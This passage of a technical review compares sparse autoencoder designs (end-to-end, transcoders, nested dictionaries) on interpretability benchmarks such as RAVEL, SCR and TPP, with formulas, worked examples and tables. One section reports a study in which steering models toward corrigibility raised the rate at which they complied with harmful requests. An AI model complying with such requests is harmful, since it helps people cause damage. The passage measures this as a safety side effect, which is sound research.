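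Chaudhary and Geiger compared the two end-to-end dictionaries with a TopK dictionary from OpenAI and a standard ReLU dictionary trained by Joseph Bloom. Neurons were the baseline, and distributed alignment search (DAS) was the supervised reference. The table shows disentangle scores in percent. Chaudhary and Geiger number layers by their output, so their layers 1 and 5 are the same places as Braun and colleagues' layers 2 and 6.

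| Units swapped | Layer 1, country | Layer 1, continent | Layer 5, country | Layer 5, continent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 94 | 96 | 94 | 96 |
| Neurons | 71 | 72 | 73 | 72 |
| TopK | 73 | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| Standard ReLU | 43 | 45 | 64 | 62 |
| End-to-end | 54 | 52 | 44 | 40 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 59 | 57 | 44 | 39 |

The main table for layer 5 appears to swap the labels of the two end-to-end dictionaries, judging by the reconstruction losses in the appendix. The rows above follow the appendix, and the scores are so close that the swap hardly matters.

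The end-to-end dictionaries scored 7 to 16 points higher than the standard ReLU dictionary at layer 1 and 20 to 23 points lower at layer 5. Neither scored close to the neurons at either layer. Chaudhary and Geiger found no evidence that end-to-end training helped separate the two attributes.

The parts of the score are more informative. These are the results, in percent, when the target was the country. The last column is the share of questions the model still answered correctly when it ran on the reconstruction without a swap.

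| Units swapped | Layer | Country changed | Continent kept | Answers kept without a swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1 | 96 | 46 | 100 |
| TopK | 1 | 95 | 51 | 95 |
| Standard ReLU | 1 | 49 | 36 | 56 |
| End-to-end | 1 | 84 | 24 | 67 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 1 | 86 | 33 | 1 |
| Neurons | 5 | 97 | 49 | 100 |
| TopK | 5 | 88 | 53 | 88 |
| Standard ReLU | 5 | 79 | 48 | 77 |
| End-to-end | 5 | 66 | 22 | 84 |
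| End-to-end with later layers | 5 | 66 | 22 | 83 |

### A higher floor than 50%

The neuron results look like those of a mask that swaps either nearly all the neurons or nearly none. At layer 1, the mask swapped 89% of the neurons when the target was the country and 12% when it was the continent. Swapping every neuron always produces the new country, and swapping none always keeps the old one, but either way the continent is right only when both cities are on the same continent. For both targets and both layers, the neurons scored 96 to 98% on the country questions and 46 to 49% on the continent questions.

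Those figures fit a test set in which nearly half of the pairs share a continent. That share is plausible for 40 cities with short, well-known names, although Chaudhary and Geiger do not publish it. If so, an intervention that does not separate the attributes at all would score about 73%, and only DAS clearly scored higher.

The same reasoning gives a rough floor for each dictionary. If its reconstruction preserves a share r of the answers, swapping all its latents should score about 0.73r. For the standard ReLU dictionary at layer 1, the floor is 41% and the score is 43%, which is weak evidence that the dictionary separates the attributes. The earlier estimate of 28% was much lower because it did not account for shared continents. For the TopK dictionary at layer 1, the floor is 69% and the score is 73%.

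The end-to-end dictionaries do not fit this pattern. At layer 5, swapping all the latents of either dictionary should score about 61%. A mask can select all the latents, so the trained masks could have matched that score, but they scored 44%. Perhaps mixing latents from two cities produces activations that the later layers handle badly, even though they can handle each city's own reconstruction. The mask training may also have failed on these dictionaries.

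At layer 1, reconstructions from the dictionary that matches later layers preserved 1% of the answers in one test set and none in the other, but swapping its latents produced the right country 86% of the time. Swapping latents can only combine the information in two reconstructions, so it should not restore facts that both have lost. Most likely, the two measurements used different procedures or one of them is wrong. The appendix describes the reconstruction figures as accuracy "after intervention", but according to the main text they involve no intervention. Two reconstruction losses in the layer 1 table are also copies of the layer 5 values. Until someone repeats the measurement, this dictionary's layer 1 scores are not reliable evidence for or against it.

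### What the study can show about the objective

The four dictionaries came from three makers, and Chaudhary and Geiger don't list the dictionaries' widths or L0 values. The TopK dictionary also uses a different sparsity rule from the rest. Chaudhary and Geiger could have isolated the effect of the objective by testing the standard dictionaries that Braun and colleagues published, which have the same training data, width and sparsity rule as their end-to-end ones.

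End-to-end dictionaries were also at a disadvantage because the swaps did not add the reconstruction error back, so the later layers received only the distorted reconstruction. At layer 5, the squared reconstruction error was about 2,320 to 2,580 for the end-to-end dictionaries and about 650 for the TopK dictionary. In principle, end-to-end training should make this distortion harmless, and to some extent it did. At layer 9, the plain end-to-end dictionary had more than twice the TopK dictionary's error but preserved about 95% of the answers, compared with 91% and 96% for TopK in the two test sets.

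End-to-end training replaces the activation at every token, while the RAVEL test replaces it only at the city's name. In the test, the later layers therefore receive one shrunken activation among ordinary ones, a mixture that never occurred in training. This affects a standard dictionary less because its reconstructions resemble ordinary activations. Running the model on reconstructions at every token, with a swap at only one, would show how much the mixture affects the scores.

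The two end-to-end dictionaries in the study were no better than neurons at separating country from continent, though the test may suit them badly. The results don't show whether end-to-end training is better than standard training, because whether the end-to-end or the standard ReLU dictionary scored higher depended on the layer.

### Output matching as a short fine-tune

Karvonen, the lead author of SAEBench, provides a better-controlled comparison on a larger model. He trained a dictionary in the standard way and added the model's output to the objective only for the last stretch of training. The loss in that stretch is

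½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α · KL), with α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

The weight on the KL divergence, α, was recomputed for every batch so that the squared error and the KL term always contribute equally to the loss. If the squared error is 200 and the KL divergence is 0.4, α is 500, and each term contributes 100 after the sum is halved. The total is still 200, the same as the squared error alone, so a sparsity penalty tuned for standard training keeps its relative strength.

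On Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuning on the final 25 million of 500 million tokens reduced the gap in prediction loss by 20 to 50%. For TopK dictionaries with k of at least 40, this matched or beat training on both the output loss and the local reconstruction error throughout. Braun and colleagues' losses do not include the local reconstruction error.

Karvonen also fine-tuned already trained SAEBench dictionaries on 15 million tokens and rescored them. He plots the scores without giving exact values, so the table shows only the direction of change relative to standard training.

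| Dictionary | RAVEL | SCR | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, fine-tuned | substantially higher | lower | lower |
| TopK, fine-tuned | slightly lower | slightly higher | slightly higher |
| TopK, trained on the output throughout | lower | lower | lower |

The ReLU gain on RAVEL probably comes from better reconstruction, which affects the score because SAEBench leaves out the error term. Output matching restores some of the knowledge that the reconstruction had lost, which raises the score even if the latents separate attributes no better than before. Computing SCR and TPP doesn't involve running the rest of the model, so those scores are unlikely to improve in the same way.

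This explanation does not cover the SAEBench TopK dictionaries, whose SCR and TPP scores rose slightly after the fine-tune. Those gains were not stable. In a separate set of TopK dictionaries that Karvonen trained from scratch, the fine-tune modestly lowered both scores. He found larger gains for the SAEBench dictionaries when he reported the best result over all numbers of deleted latents, but picking the best of several noisy scores tends to inflate the result.

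A short fine-tune may not change much about which concepts the latents represent. Karvonen found that a rank-2 adjustment to the dictionary's weights captured more than half of the improvement in prediction loss. Such a simple correction is more likely to fix an error shared across latents, such as activations that are too small, than to reorganise thousands of them.

Training on the output throughout had a larger, negative effect. Those dictionaries preserved the model's predictions about as well as the fine-tuned ones, but scored notably lower on RAVEL, SCR, TPP and feature absorption. Karvonen suggests that the order of the data may be the cause. Standard training usually shuffles activations from many texts, whereas output training needs whole passages, so neighbouring examples resemble each other. This explanation seems insufficient, because the standard dictionaries in this experiment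 were trained on the same unshuffled data. Raising the batch size from 2 to 32 passages also made little difference to the scores of fine-tuned dictionaries.

Karvonen also suggests that end-to-end latents may follow the model's real computation more closely but be harder to interpret with current tests. This could explain low scores on tests that compare latents with human concepts. It is a weaker explanation for low scores on RAVEL, which measures only whether swapping latents changes the model's answers in the intended way. His result is the best evidence that output training harms disentanglement, but he reports no repeat runs with other seeds, and his training included the local term, unlike Braun and colleagues' version.

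### Adapting the model to the dictionary

*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) leaves the dictionary unchanged and trains small additions to the language model's weights so that its predictions with the dictionary inserted match its predictions without it. On Google's public Gemma Scope dictionaries, this closed 30 to 55% of the gap in prediction loss between the two cases.

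They scored one TopK dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, with 18,432 latents and an L0 of 64, before and after adapting the model. The average SCR score over different numbers of deleted latents rose from 0.289 to 0.314, and the best from 0.448 to 0.526. For TPP, the average rose from 0.111 to 0.145 and the best from 0.372 to 0.412. RAVEL was not yet part of SAEBench. Since Chanin's audit found both SCR and TPP noisy, gains of this size on one dictionary are weak evidence that adapting the model helps.

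Any real gain must also come from a change in the activations that the dictionary reads, because SCR and TPP don't use the layers after the dictionary. Such a change is possible because Chen and colleagues also adapted the layers before the dictionary. A gain would then mean that the model suits its dictionary better, not that the dictionary is better for the original model.

Their steering test used four latents, one each for machine learning, San Francisco, Donald Trump and Covid-19. They amplified each latent and measured how much this raised the probability the model assigned to texts on that subject, on a scale where the original probabilities run from 0 to 100. Adapting the model increased the effect by 0.44 to 2.50 points, with little change on unrelated texts. All four gains were statistically significant but small, and the test did not check whether the model could write fluent text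 about the subject.

### Choosing latents by their gradient

Olmo and colleagues found another way to use the model's output, which leaves the training objective alone. Their gradient SAE minimises the ordinary reconstruction error but changes how TopK ranks the latents. Each latent's raw value zᵢ receives the score

zᵢ (1 + β |dᵢ · g|)

where g is the gradient of the model's prediction loss with respect to the activation, and dᵢ is the decoder direction. The product zᵢ |dᵢ · g| estimates how much the loss would change if the latent were turned off. The k latents with the highest scores stay on at their raw values.

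In the "Paris" example, the raw values are 3.2 for France and 2.4 for city, so TopK with k = 1 keeps France. Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000 because the gradients are tiny. With this β, if |dᵢ · g| is 0.00001 for France and 0.00003 for city, the scores are 6.4 and 9.6, and the gradient SAE keeps city instead. Since only the selected latents receive training updates, the dictionary gradually shifts towards directions that affect the output.

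One experiment compared a gradient SAE with a plain TopK dictionary on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small at an L0 of 32. The test was to add each latent's direction to the activation and measure the increase in probability of the tokens that the direction most strongly promotes. The average increase was more than five times as large for the gradient SAE, and the probability of other tokens rose less. The strongest latents in the two dictionaries were about equally strong, but the gradient SAE had a higher average because fewer of its latents had almost no effect. Three human raters found its latents about as interpretable as the TopK dictionary's, and those of an end-to-end TopK dictionary slightly less so.

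This resembles filtering latents by output score, but the selection happens during training. The filtering experiments on AxBench suggest that it could help steering, but the two tests measure different things, since a direction can make "hair" more probable without helping the model write a sensible answer that mentions hair. Olmo and colleagues leave open whether the gain on individual tokens extends to more abstract concepts.

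Gradient selection would also complicate a RAVEL test. The gradient depends on the text both before and after a token, so the same city name could activate different latents in "Paris is a city in the country of" and "People in Paris speak". A mask chosen on one kind of prompt might then miss the relevant latents on another.

Olmo and colleagues report no RAVEL, SCR or TPP scores. Neither they nor Braun and colleagues, Karvonen, or Chen and colleagues report an AxBench score for any of these dictionaries. The existing steering results measure changes in token probabilities, so they cannot show whether output-trained latents would work better than a difference-of-means direction for producing readable text about a chosen concept.

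## Transcoders: training to predict a layer's output

End-to-end training optimizes a dictionary for the model's final predictions, whereas a transcoder is trained to predict the output of one layer's MLP from its input. Its latents therefore describe a step of computation instead of a stored state. Nobody appears to have published a RAVEL, SCR, TPP or AxBench score for an ordinary transcoder. The evidence for transcoders comes from other measures, and there is a structural reason to expect low RAVEL scores when an experimenter edits only one layer.

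### The loss, the bypass and the cross-layer version

Let x be the vector an MLP reads at one token, and y the vector it adds to the residual stream. The transcoder computes

ŷ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

loss = ‖y − ŷ‖² + sparsity penalty

A transcoder can use any of the usual sparsity rules. An SAE on the MLP's output has the same loss, but it computes its activations from y, the vector it reconstructs, so its latents can reflect only the MLP's output. A transcoder computes its activations from the MLP's input, so its latents can also distinguish two inputs that produce the same output.

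A transcoder has trouble with the parts of an MLP that behave almost linearly. If 50 latents are active, small changes in x can move their sum only within a 50-dimensional subspace, while an ordinary MLP can respond in many more directions. The skip-transcoder adds a linear bypass, a matrix S trained along with the rest:

ŷ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ + Sx

*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) starts both S and the decoder at zero, so training begins from a constant prediction. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which covers Google's dictionaries for its Gemma 3 models, found that the bypass improved reconstruction at a given L0.

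A cross-layer transcoder covers all the MLPs together. Each latent reads the residual stream at one layer k and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

ŷ(l) = b(l) + Σₖ≤ₗ Σᵢ fᵢ(k) dᵢ(k→l)

The loss sums the squared errors across all layers. One cross-layer latent can then represent a feature that separate transcoders would have to relearn at each layer. McDougall and colleagues found that these latents gave smaller graphs of the steps behind a prediction. The decoder needs a set of directions for every pair of layers, which is computationally demanding, and they trained this version only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

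| Dictionary | Reads | Predicts | Prediction outside the latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the residual stream | the stream after a layer | the same vector | b |
| SAE on the MLP output | y | y | b |
| Transcoder | x | y | b |
| Skip-transcoder | x | y | b + Sx |
| Cross-layer transcoder | x at every layer | y at every layer | b, plus Sx if it has a bypass |

### Evidence from automated interpretability

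The best-known claim for transcoders comes from a 2025 comparison with SAEs by a team that included two of the three researchers behind *Binary Sparse Coding*. As Quirke and colleagues summarise it, transcoders and skip-transcoders scored higher on average than SAEs on interpretability. Plain transcoders sometimes reconstructed worse than SAEs, but the bypass in skip-transcoders removed that disadvantage without lowering interpretability.

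Interpretability here means an automated score. In Quirke and colleagues' version, a language model reads 40 texts that activate a latent, writes a description, and uses it to sort new texts into those that activate the latent and those that don't. The score depends on when a latent fires, not on its decoder direction, so it is a weak predictor of steering performance, as Wang and colleagues found for SAEs.

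Quirke and colleagues found something similar within skip-transcoders. They sorted latents into groups by interpretability score, with about the same total number of activations in each group, and deleted one group at a time. Deleting a group raised the model's prediction loss by the same amount for nearly all groups, except two with very high scores.

They also ran a sparse probing test, which measures how well a few latents can classify text. Ordinary skip-transcoders on SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, scored between 60.3 and 74.7 across four layers. The results include no SAE for comparison, and the test doesn't intervene on the model.

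### Recovering the neurons of a sparse model

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) trained a five-layer model on short children's stories. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but only the 8 most active can fire on any token, so the MLP's output is a sum of 8 known vectors. A good dictionary should find those vectors, which is a check that most transcoder studies lack.

An SAE and a transcoder were trained on the output of the same MLP, each with 8,192 latents and 8 active per token. Each true vector was matched to the closest decoder direction, and the cosine similarities of these pairs were averaged.

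| | SAE on the MLP output | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Normalised reconstruction error | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Average similarity to the true vectors | 0.465 | 0.709 |

Random directions would score about 0.24 on the second measure, because with 8,192 of them in 256 dimensions, some will be close to any target by chance. The transcoder kept its lead when Korznikov and colleagues allowed 4 or 16 active latents, or switched to BatchTopK or a nested design. They ran three seeds for each setting.

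In this model, the transcoder's task may be easier than the SAE's, although they call it harder because only the SAE is given y. The MLP selects its neurons by applying a linear map to x and keeping the largest values, and a TopK transcoder's encoder does the same. The SAE has to infer in a single step which 8 of 8,192 vectors, many of them overlapping, were summed to produce a 256-entry output. The transcoder keeps this advantage when the number of active latents or the sparsity rule changes.

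An ordinary MLP has no such sparse set of neurons to copy. Korznikov and colleagues also trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and each dense neuron mixed roughly 150 of the sparse MLP's neurons. A fairer test would be to train both kinds of dictionary on the dense MLP and check them against the sparse MLP's neurons.

Recovering known features better does not necessarily raise RAVEL scores. In the earlier study of SAEs with random parts, also led by Korznikov, TopK recovered known features far better than other SAE types on artificial data but showed no comparable advantage on Gemma-2-2B.

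### What a swap changes

A RAVEL swap on a residual-stream SAE can change everything the stream carries about the country, whichever layer put it there. A transcoder controls only what one MLP adds. If r is the stream before the MLP writes to it, the stream after a swap is

r(Paris) + ŷ(Paris, with the selected latents set to their Tokyo values)

The first term still describes Paris. In the two-entry example, the activation (0, 4) at "Paris" has a coordinate of 3.2 along the France direction. Suppose the last MLP wrote 1.0 of that and earlier layers wrote the other 2.2. At "Tokyo", the same MLP wrote −1.0. A perfect transcoder with a perfect mask replaces +1.0 with −1.0, so the coordinate becomes 1.2. An SAE on the residual stream could replace the whole coordinate with Tokyo's −2.4. If later layers output "Japan" only when the coordinate is negative, the transcoder's swap fails even though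 its latents separate country from city perfectly.

A bypass weakens the swap further. If the bypass Sx carries 0.4 of the MLP's 1.0, and −0.4 of the −1.0 for Tokyo, swapping the latents changes the MLP's contribution only from 1.0 to −0.2, and the coordinate ends at 2.0.

Transcoders should get a low cause score and a high isolate score. If a swap changed the country 15% of the time and preserved the other attributes 95% of the time, the disentangle score would be 0.55, barely above the score for doing nothing. This prediction is inferred from the architecture, and no published experiment seems to have tested it on transcoders. The limit on the cause score would be weaker at a layer whose MLP supplies most of what the model knows about the country. The same limit applies to an SAE on the MLP's output, so that SAE is the right control, rather than one on the residual stream.

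Research on residual-stream SAEs suggests that the limit matters in practice. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for groups of latents in Gemma-2-2B that fire together across layers. Most groups for particular countries began at the first layer, so the stream already carries the country's identity by the middle of the model.

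Deng and colleagues then deleted one country's group and amplified another's at every layer the groups covered. The model gave the capital, currency or language of the new country in 96% of cases on average. This shows that editing many layers together can work, but it isn't a RAVEL result, because the edit was supposed to change all three facts at once and the researchers tuned the strength of the amplification.

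An experimenter could likewise swap transcoder latents at many layers together, or use a cross-layer transcoder, whose latents write to several layers. The token's initial vector and everything the attention modules wrote to the stream would still belong to Paris. The mask would also grow, to 163,840 trainable numbers for ten layers of 16,384 latents, which is more than twice the size of the masks that gave some control over attributes even with random directions.

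### Turning a transcoder into a residual-stream dictionary

Adding the input back to a skip-transcoder's prediction gives a dictionary for the residual stream:

x + ŷ = b + Σ fᵢ(x)dᵢ + (S + I)x

I is the identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged. The result predicts the stream after the MLP from the stream before it. The conversion requires no retraining because x cancels out of the error: (x + y) − (x + ŷ) = y − ŷ. In Gemma models, the MLP takes a rescaled copy of the stream as input, so the identity has to act on the original stream and S on the rescaled copy.

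The conversion lets an experimenter run tests written for residual-stream SAEs, but it makes some of the scores misleading. Suppose the squared error is 1, the variance of the MLP's output is 10 and the variance of the stream is 100. The conversion lowers the unexplained share of the variance from 10% to 1%, though the latents are the same.

RAVEL has a similar problem when the test leaves out the error term. The converted transcoder passes almost the whole stream through the identity, so its score would start near 0.5 and could beat that of an SAE with poor reconstruction without changing any attribute. Deletion tests are instead biased against the transcoder. In SCR, even if one transcoder latent captured this MLP's entire contribution and was deleted, a probe could still detect gender from what earlier layers wrote to the stream.

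### Published interventions on transcoder latents

Two recent studies change transcoder latents and measure the effect on behavior, though neither compares transcoders with SAEs.

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) used transcoders for every MLP in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model must write "an" if it is going to say "accountant". The selected latents were active at the last token and either promoted the planned word or had that word in at least 5 of their 10 most activating texts. Setting these latents to zero made the correct "an" less probable, and raising them to five times their value made it much more probable in cases the model had got wrong. The effect on sentences that needed "a" was close to zero. Raising randomly chosen latents never helped.

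The latents therefore affect the model in a specific way. However, the measure is the probability of one short word, and some of the latents were selected because they promote the planned word, which is similar to filtering by output score. In a separate steering test, amplifying the latents often produced the planned word but seldom the matching article.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *STR*, report steering results that look much stronger. They replaced one MLP in each of three models with a transcoder and steered the models toward corrigibility, meaning a stated willingness to accept correction. Steering can inadvertently make a model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the percentage of such requests that succeeded under one steering method, on three safety datasets that Yu and colleagues did not use in training.

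| Model | No steering | Steering the original model | Steering the transcoder's latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 11.4 | 42.5 | 14.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.2 | 20.4 | 15.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 10.9 | 35.0 | 12.9 |

Steering toward corrigibility worked about as well as before on Gemma-3-4B and better on the other two models. But Yu and colleagues had trained the transcoder for this purpose, with a loss that contained no reconstruction error. The loss rewarded the target behavior under steering and penalised any change in the steered model's answers to harmful requests or in the unsteered model's predictions. The gain could come from this supervision rather than from predicting an MLP's output. Steering with an ordinary transcoder, or with an SAE retrained under the same supervision, would separate the two explanations.

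### The comparison that would settle it

Most of the material for a matched test of SAEs and transcoders is already public. For four layers of each Gemma 3 model, Gemma Scope 2 includes SAEs on the MLP output and transcoders with and without the bypass. Both have widths of about 16,000, 65,000 and 262,000 latents and target L0 values of 10, 50 and 150. McDougall and colleagues evaluated reconstruction and interpretability but published no RAVEL, concept-removal or steering scores. They mention using nested training for their SAEs, so a fair comparison requires checking whether the transcoders had it too. An older collection, *gemma-scope-2b-pt-transcoders*, covers Gemma-2-2B, the model SAEBench uses.

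The RAVEL test would apply the same swap to both dictionaries. The SAE would read the MLP's output and the transcoder its input, each with its own trained mask, and both would edit the MLP's output. Each dictionary would need scores with and without its error term. McDougall and colleagues found that reconstructions raised the model's prediction loss less for MLP outputs than for the residual stream, so leaving out the error term should do less damage here.

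Three references would make the scores readable:

- Swapping the whole MLP output shows how often this layer can change the answer at all.
- DAS on the MLP output shows how well a linear subspace can separate the attributes there.
- A mask on the MLP's own neurons shows whether either dictionary improves on units the model already has. This baseline matters because, as its subtitle puts it, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

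SCR and TPP could run on the MLP output alone, with probes trained on that vector. For steering, the experimenter would scale all decoder directions to length 1, since transcoder training does not always fix their length. The same rule would be used to choose latents and labels in both dictionaries. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* contains both kinds of dictionary for an instruction-tuned model, so using it would avoid the mismatch in AxBench's tests on Gemma-2-2B.

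Retraining more dictionaries would let the test detect smaller differences. Vafaii and colleagues retrained one SAE configuration from five seeds and found a standard deviation of 0.009 in the RAVEL disentangle score. With three seeds per dictionary, the smallest reliable gap would then be about 0.02. If the spread were as large as in the study of SAEs with random parts, that gap would be 0.11. Gemma Scope 2 includes repeat seeds for only one combination of width and L0, so a larger test would need new training runs. That test should also begin at the layer where swapping the whole MLP output changes the most answers. At a layer where the swap rarely changes the answer, both dictionaries would score near 0.5, however different their latents were.

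## Nested dictionaries: reconstruction from several prefixes

A nested dictionary reads and reconstructs the same activation as a standard SAE, but its loss also includes the error from reconstructing with only the first part of the dictionary. Of the four families, it has the best published scores on RAVEL and the concept-removal tests. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (*Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025) designed it to prevent feature absorption, in which a general latent stops firing because a more specific latent has taken over its direction.

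### The nested loss

The latents have a fixed order, and x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m of them:

x̂(m) = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ

The loss adds up the squared errors of several prefixes of this list:

loss = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖² + α · (auxiliary term)

The longest prefix is the whole dictionary. The auxiliary term, which TopK designs also use, keeps latents from going dead. With a single prefix, the loss is the same as that of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE.

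For Gemma-2-2B, Bussmann and colleagues used prefixes of 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536 latents. BatchTopK first chooses the active latents across the whole dictionary, and each prefix then uses the ones it contains. A latent among the first 2,048 therefore affects all five reconstruction errors, while one after position 30,720 affects only the last. Training with five prefixes took about 50% longer than standard training.

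The loss places common, general concepts in the earliest latents. In a nested dictionary with 36,864 latents, an average of 22 of the 32 latents active on a token were among the first 2,304.

### Why the loss discourages absorption

Suppose "Europe" and "France" are perpendicular directions, each present at strength 1 in the activation for "Paris". Cities elsewhere in Europe have only the "Europe" component. A dictionary can represent Paris with two separate latents, or with a single "France" latent that points halfway between the two directions and so represents both. In the second case, the "Europe" latent fires on Madrid but not on Paris.

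| Dictionary | "Europe" latent on Paris | "France" latent on Paris | Active latents | Error, whole dictionary | Error, "Europe" latent alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate latents | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| "Europe" absorbed | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Both dictionaries reconstruct Paris perfectly, but the one with absorption uses fewer active latents, so a standard loss favours it. If "Europe" is in the first prefix and "France" only in the second, a nested loss also includes the error in the last column, which absorption doubles.

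BatchTopK has no sparsity penalty but fixes the number of active latents, so absorption frees a slot for another latent. That latent was not selected before, so its value v is below 1. If its direction is perpendicular to the others, it lowers the squared error by v². In a standard dictionary, absorption adds no error to offset this reduction. In the nested dictionary, absorption adds 1 to the squared error of the first prefix, which exceeds the reduction if the new latent lies outside that prefix. If the new latent lies inside, the reduction counts in both prefixes, and absorption can still lower the total loss when v is above 0.71. The nested loss therefore weakens the incentive for absorption but does not remove it.

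The protection also requires a prefix boundary between the two latents. If "Europe" and "France" are both among the first 2,048 latents, every prefix contains both, and the loss favors absorption as much as it does in a standard dictionary. Drawing the prefix lengths at random for each batch would eventually place a boundary between any two latents. When Bussmann and colleagues tried this, the scores were similar to those with fixed prefixes, and slightly worse for SCR and sparse probing.

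### What absorption does to a RAVEL swap

To change the continent of "Paris" to Asia while keeping its country, an experimenter would copy the values of the "Europe" and "Asia" latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris". If a "France" latent has absorbed "Europe" and a "Japan" latent has absorbed "Asia", both continent latents are zero on both cities, so the swap changes nothing and the model still answers "Europe".

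The binary mask could select the "France" and "Japan" latents instead, but that would change the country as well as the continent, so the cause score would rise and the isolate score would fall. With separate latents, the swap sets "Europe" to 0 and "Asia" to 1 and leaves "France" unchanged.

By this reasoning, a nested objective should improve RAVEL scores if absorption affects the attributes RAVEL tests. The usual absorption score cannot confirm that it does, because it is based on a spelling task.

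### Tests on known features and children's stories

Bussmann and colleagues first tested the design on artificial data with a known hierarchy. They arranged 20 on/off features in a tree, where each feature could be active only if its parent was, and gave each feature its own direction in a 20-dimensional space. They trained a standard SAE and a nested one, each with 20 latents, a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty. For the nested SAE, they drew ten prefix lengths at random for each batch.

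In the standard SAE, parent latents turned off whenever a child was active, and the decoder directions of parents and children were similar. In the nested SAE, the parents stayed active and almost every latent matched one true direction, apart from small traces of other features. The data were easy in one respect, since the space had as many dimensions as features and no features had to be in superposition.

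The same fault appeared in dictionaries for a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including "she", "girl" and the names "Lily" and "Sue". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily", which had its own latent. A nested dictionary with 25,000 latents had both a latent for "Lily" and a latent that fired on female names without such gaps.

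### How SAEBench measures absorption

Nobody has a list of the true hierarchies in a real language model, so Karvonen and colleagues use first letters as a substitute. Every token that starts with S should activate a latent for "starts with S". The score comes from four steps:

1. The experimenter trains a linear probe for each letter on the model's activations. Its direction p, of length 1, stands for the true feature.
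2. The experimenter finds the letter's main latents: the one that best classifies the letter, plus any further latent that raises the classification score (F1) by more than 0.03.
3. For each test token that the probe classifies correctly, the experimenter adds up the contributions fᵢ(dᵢ · p) of the main latents. If the sum is smaller than the activation's own projection onto p, other latents with positive contributions count as absorbing latents.
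4. The absorption score for the token is

absorption = (contribution of absorbing latents) / (contribution of absorbing latents + contribution of main latents)

For the token "short", the activation might have a projection of 10 onto the S direction. If the "starts with S" latent contributes 2 and a latent for the word "short" contributes 6, the score is 6/(2 + 6) = 0.75. A token whose main latents cover the whole projection scores 0. The dictionary's score is the average over all correctly classified tokens.

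With the published settings, any other active latent with a positive contribution, however small, counts as absorbing. A low score may therefore be partly due to accidental overlap between directions.

### Absorption in nested and BatchTopK dictionaries

The table compares nested dictionaries with plain BatchTopK dictionaries of the same width and L0. The first row comes from Bussmann and colleagues. The other rows come from *C2R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trained its own dictionaries of both kinds. Its second Gemma row averages five training runs, with 95% confidence intervals.

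| Model and layer | Training text | L0 | BatchTopK | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | The Pile | 40 | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | The Pile | 100 | 0.192 | 0.016 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | OpenWebText | 100 | 0.191 ± 0.024 | 0.036 ± 0.007 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 20 | OpenWebText | 100 | 0.109 | 0.021 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 20 | OpenWebText | 100 | 0.147 | 0.035 |
| Qwen3-8B, layer 20 | OpenWebText | 100 | 0.007 | 0.003 |

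The nested dictionary had less absorption in every row, usually by a factor of four or more. Over five runs, the difference was far larger than the variation between runs. On Qwen3-8B, neither dictionary had much absorption, so nesting had little to reduce. On Gemma, the difference was also smaller at an L0 of 100 than at 40, which fits SAEBench's finding that higher L0 generally reduces absorption.

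In runs on 200 million tokens, Bussmann and colleagues found that three prefixes gave more absorption than five but preserved the model's predictions better. Ten prefixes reduced absorption slightly further but made predictions and automated interpretability scores much worse. Weighting each prefix in proportion to the number of latents it adds, instead of equally, improved predictions but increased absorption. Absorption thus falls as the loss puts more emphasis on short prefixes, which supports the claim that the objective itself causes the reduction.

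Latents in nested dictionaries also overlap less. Bussmann and colleagues trained small SAEs on the decoder directions of each dictionary. These SAEs explained 55% of the variance among BatchTopK's directions but 42% among the nested dictionary's. Lower explained variance means that fewer latents are combinations of shared parts.

### SAEBench's comparison of seven designs

In SAEBench, nested dictionaries with 65,000 latents did best on five of eight tests at L0 values between 40 and 200: absorption, RAVEL, SCR, TPP and sparse probing. The lead on sparse probing means little, since Karvonen and colleagues report that all designs scored within a narrow range on it.

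The nested design's advantage came with slightly worse reconstruction. At an L0 of 40, it explained 70% of the variance in the activations, compared with 72% for BatchTopK. At L0 values below 100, it ranked fifth of the seven designs at preserving the model's predictions, ahead of only P-annealing and ReLU. At higher L0 values, it did about as well as most of the others.

Reconstruction quality may explain ReLU's low scores on RAVEL and the concept-removal tests, but it probably doesn't explain the nested dictionaries' lead, because they reconstruct slightly worse than BatchTopK.

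Karvonen and colleagues put the lead on SCR and absorption at 30 to 40%, without saying whether they mean percentage points or a relative difference. The separately trained dictionaries of Jin and colleagues also show large differences at an L0 of 100:

| Test | TopK | BatchTopK | Nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | 0.048 | 0.035 | 0.117 |
| TPP | 0.004 | 0.005 | 0.037 |

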